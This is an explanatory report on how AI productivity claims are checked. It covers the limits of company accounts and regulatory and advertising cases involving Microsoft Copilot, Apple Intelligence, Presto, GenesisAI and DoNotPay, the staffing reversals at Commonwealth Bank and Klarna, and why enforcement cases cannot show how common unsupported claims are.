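Company accounts record what customers paid, so better quality appears in them only if it leads to higher prices or more sales. If an insurer uses an AI assistant to answer complaints in an hour instead of two days, its customers benefit immediately, but its revenue changes only later, if fewer of them leave. By then, other things will have affected renewals too. When competition forces firms to pass their savings on in lower prices, the gain may never appear in their accounts.

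Across all firms, Yu and colleagues' estimate for revenue per employee at a score of 5 is −3.1 per cent, give or take 4.7 points. If the comparison is fair, a gain of more than about 2 per cent is unlikely. But the study could easily miss a smaller gain, such as the 1.25 per cent that the well-used assistant in the earlier example added to its firm's productivity. The researchers would need about 29 times as much data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size, and the index has only 500 companies.

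Company accounts and official records also appear with a delay. The Danish payroll data stop at the end of 2024 and the American filings at 2025, so neither covers the large improvement in coding agents during 2026. Most annual filings that cover all of 2026 will appear in 2027.

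## Enforcement cases and withdrawn products: claims checked afterwards

Regulators and advertising bodies can compare a specific claim about an AI product with the evidence for it, which can't be done from company accounts. In 2025 the US advertising industry's review body decided that a survey of users' opinions did not support one of Microsoft's productivity claims. Microsoft dropped five other claims before the reviewers had examined them. In a more serious case, a company told investors that its AI had eliminated human order taking at restaurants, but in fact workers in the Philippines and India were entering the orders.

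A gap between claim and result can arise in three ways. The claim may be false when the company makes it, like the one about restaurant orders. It may be true but uninformative to a buyer, like a statement that most users say they are more productive. Or it may be a forecast that the company believes but that turns out to be wrong.

### Microsoft's productivity claims

The National Advertising Division is part of a self-regulation system that the US advertising industry set up in 1971. It can recommend changes to an advertisement but can't fine anyone. During routine monitoring, it asked Microsoft for evidence behind several claims about Microsoft 365 Copilot.

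The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) examines a claim on Microsoft's website that 67 per cent of users "say they are more productive" at 6 weeks, 70 per cent at 10 weeks and 75 per cent after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work and rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. The reviewers answered that the survey had measured perceived rather than actual productivity, and that people who know what Copilot is for may be biased in its favour. They considered the claim objective despite the word "say", because it gave exact percentages and time periods. They recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

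The statement accurately reported what users said but, like the similar answers in McKinsey's survey, didn't show how much more productive they felt. The rise from 67 to 75 per cent may also mean little, because the survey grouped people by how long they had used Copilot. If 100 people start using it and 67 feel more productive, the percentage can rise without anyone changing their mind. When 11 of the other 33 stop before the tenth week, the 67 make up 75 per cent of the 89 remaining users.

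Copilot may still save time. The randomised experiment found that licence holders spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. An advertisement based on that result would have been less impressive but much better supported.

The five claims Microsoft dropped were that Copilot users completed everyday tasks 29 per cent faster, that they wrote first drafts 43 per cent faster, that Copilot saved 420 hours a day, that 71 per cent of users said it saved them time on mundane tasks, and that firms could expect a return of 112 to 457 per cent over three years. Microsoft told the reviewers that it had removed these claims in the ordinary course of business, so they did not assess whether the figures were right. The projected return was a forecast, since Copilot went on sale to large firms in November 2023 and no customer could have had three years of results when the case closed in May 2025.

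Microsoft's claims about what Copilot can do were better supported. Its demonstrations convinced the reviewers that Copilot could summarise documents and draft new ones. The advertising didn't mention that Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words or rewrite at most 3,000. But Microsoft's records showed that people rarely ran into such limits, and the reviewers accepted this.

The reviewers were less satisfied with the word "seamlessly", because Business Chat, the general chat window, could produce only text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint themselves. They recommended that Microsoft make this clear. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) quotes Microsoft's reply that it disagreed with some of the conclusions but would follow the recommendations.

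### Apple's features that were "available now"

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in June 2024. It advertised the features heavily around the launch of the iPhone 16 that September and described them as "Available Now" at the top of its web page. The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) compares that claim with the features' release dates.

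| Feature | Release date |
|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence software | 28 October 2024 |
| Image tools and access to ChatGPT | 11 December 2024 |
| Notifications sorted by priority | 31 March 2025 |
| Siri's awareness of the screen and personal context, and its actions across apps | Not released by 10 April 2025 |

Apple pointed to its press releases and to a footnote where it had disclosed that some features would come in later updates. The reviewers found the footnote too small and too far from the claim, and said it contradicted the main message. They concluded that Apple had no support for its claims about the image tools, ChatGPT and priority notifications when it first made them. Apple disagreed with this finding but promised to follow the recommendations.

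The Siri features probably involve a failed forecast as well as a false claim. Apple was wrong from the start to list them under "Available Now". It had also planned to release them by a certain date, and said during the review that it would miss it. Apple added a bold notice that the features were still in development, and permanently withdrew a commercial that showed the new Siri at work. The reviewers didn't assess the commercial and had no reason to ask whether Apple had believed in its original schedule.

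### The price of Microsoft 365 in Australia

A company can also mislead customers about whether they have to buy an AI feature. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court over its subscriptions for home users. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled roughly 2.7 million customers after it added Copilot to their plans and raised the price. The yearly price of a Personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars, and that of a Family plan from 139 to 179.

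Microsoft emailed subscribers about the new price and how to cancel. The emails did not mention a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which subscribers could find only by starting to cancel. The regulator alleges that Microsoft hid this option on purpose to get more people onto the higher-priced plans.

The case matters for measuring demand as well as for consumer rights. If all 2.7 million customers had paid the full increase for a year, Microsoft would have received an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. Nobody could have told from its accounts which customers wanted Copilot and which didn't know they could refuse it.

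Microsoft apologised ten days after the case began and admitted that its communication about the plans had fallen short of its standards (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds*). According to a copy of the email on Microsoft Learn (2025), the company's support site, Family subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of 2025 would get back the difference in price since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. The share of people who accepted would be a rare measure of how many didn't think Copilot was worth the increase, but it would be too low, because many customers who don't want a feature will also ignore an email about it.

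Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and the law firm Maddocks describes it in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices and that neither its emails nor its October 2024 blog post mentioned the Classic plan. But it argues that software subscribers expect the product to change, and that Classic was only a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. It also points out that a January 2025 blog post did mention the plan.

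Maddocks expects this defence to be difficult because a court will look at the main impression the emails gave an ordinary customer. That reading of the emails seems right to me, but it is one firm's prediction, and the court had not yet decided the case.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026 into whether customers got clear information about their options before renewal (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA planned to gather evidence until the end of the year and had made no finding.

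### Presto's human order takers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices false claims to investors. Its most instructive AI case concerns Presto Automation, which supplied restaurants with tablets that let diners pay at the table. Presto began moving into AI around 2021 and went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. Its main AI product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants.

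In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that the first version of Presto's own technology transcribed the customer's speech, and a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India, entered the order from the text. The software could not process any order without this help. A newer version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 per cent of orders.

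Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If staff stepped in on 5 of 100 orders and remote workers entered all 100, the rate would be 95 per cent even though the AI had completed no orders by itself. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was quoting such figures to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

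Some restaurants may still have benefited because their own staff had fewer orders to take. A study of their wage bills could have found a real saving and credited it to AI, even though much of it came from moving the work to people elsewhere.

Presto corrected its statements in late 2023, after it learned of the investigation. It settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again but imposed no fine because of its finances and cooperation. By then Presto was no longer listed on Nasdaq. Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would continue the business as a private company.

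### Forecasts without a basis

The SEC has brought cases against smaller companies too. Fortune (2024) reported charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said its AI could predict which companies were about to succeed.

According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the start-up GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for an online marketplace for AI products. It forecast revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024. The SEC alleged that the forecasts were misleading and had no reasonable basis, since the marketplace remained in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The SEC also said that GenesisAI had claimed a customer waiting list that did not exist.

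GenesisAI and its founder settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2 per cent of the money raised. GenesisAI was not an established firm adding AI to its product, but the same test applies to firms that are. A vendor's mistaken forecast of a large return can be made in good faith if it is based on the vendor's own trial data, but not if the vendor has no data or knows that its data contradict the forecast.

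More cases may follow. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies tell investors. Levine's *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) describes a shareholder lawsuit in which a pension fund alleges that Microsoft hid problems with Copilot while telling investors that its AI business was doing well. If the case gets far enough, the court could require Microsoft to produce unpublished records of Copilot use.

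### A "robot lawyer" that nobody had tested

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, which requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

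DoNotPay's mistake was to promise a level of performance it had not measured. The FTC didn't have to prove that its legal documents were bad, and some customers may well have got what they needed. The National Advertising Division cited the FTC's final order, from January 2025, in both its Microsoft and its Apple decisions.

### Two companies that changed course

Companies that deploy AI can also be wrong about its effects. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank cancelled the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided it no longer needed the jobs.

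This seems to show that the bank misjudged how many staff it would need, not that the bot was useless. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, the bank would need more staff even though the bot worked as described.

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had lowered quality by focusing too much on cost and would hire people so that customers could always reach a human.

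Many readers took this as a sign that the AI had failed, but Klarna kept the assistant. Later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents. Both staffing figures are Klarna's own estimates of how many people it would otherwise have needed. They don't measure service quality, which Siemiatkowski said had suffered.

### Why cases can't show how common the gaps are

These cases prove that gaps between claims and results exist, but the people who found them were looking for problems, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are. Suppose vendors make 1,000 claims about AI, and 50 are false. A regulator investigates the ten that look most suspicious and finds that eight are false. It could have found the same 80 per cent if 300 of the 1,000 claims had been false, because that figure depends on how well the regulator chose its targets.

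A growing number of cases wouldn't by itself show that vendors have become less honest, because the number could also grow if more people were checking their claims. In *AI Washing and the Law*, Protzmann calls exaggerated AI claims a high-priority target for regulators, competitors and litigators.

News coverage is selective in a different way. News outlets report a bank's apology to 45 employees but not a bot's years of answering routine calls. Companies announce their big successes, as Klarna did, but have little reason to publicise small failures. A firm that lets 200 unused seats expire doesn't have to tell anyone. Ordinary results, both good and bad, are therefore the most likely to be missing.

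A random sample of claims would give a much better estimate of how many are unsupported. Researchers could pick 200 from vendors' websites and ask for the evidence behind each. If a fifth turned out to be unsupported, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. The evidence would be hard to get, because vendors rarely have to show it outside a legal case or an advertising review.
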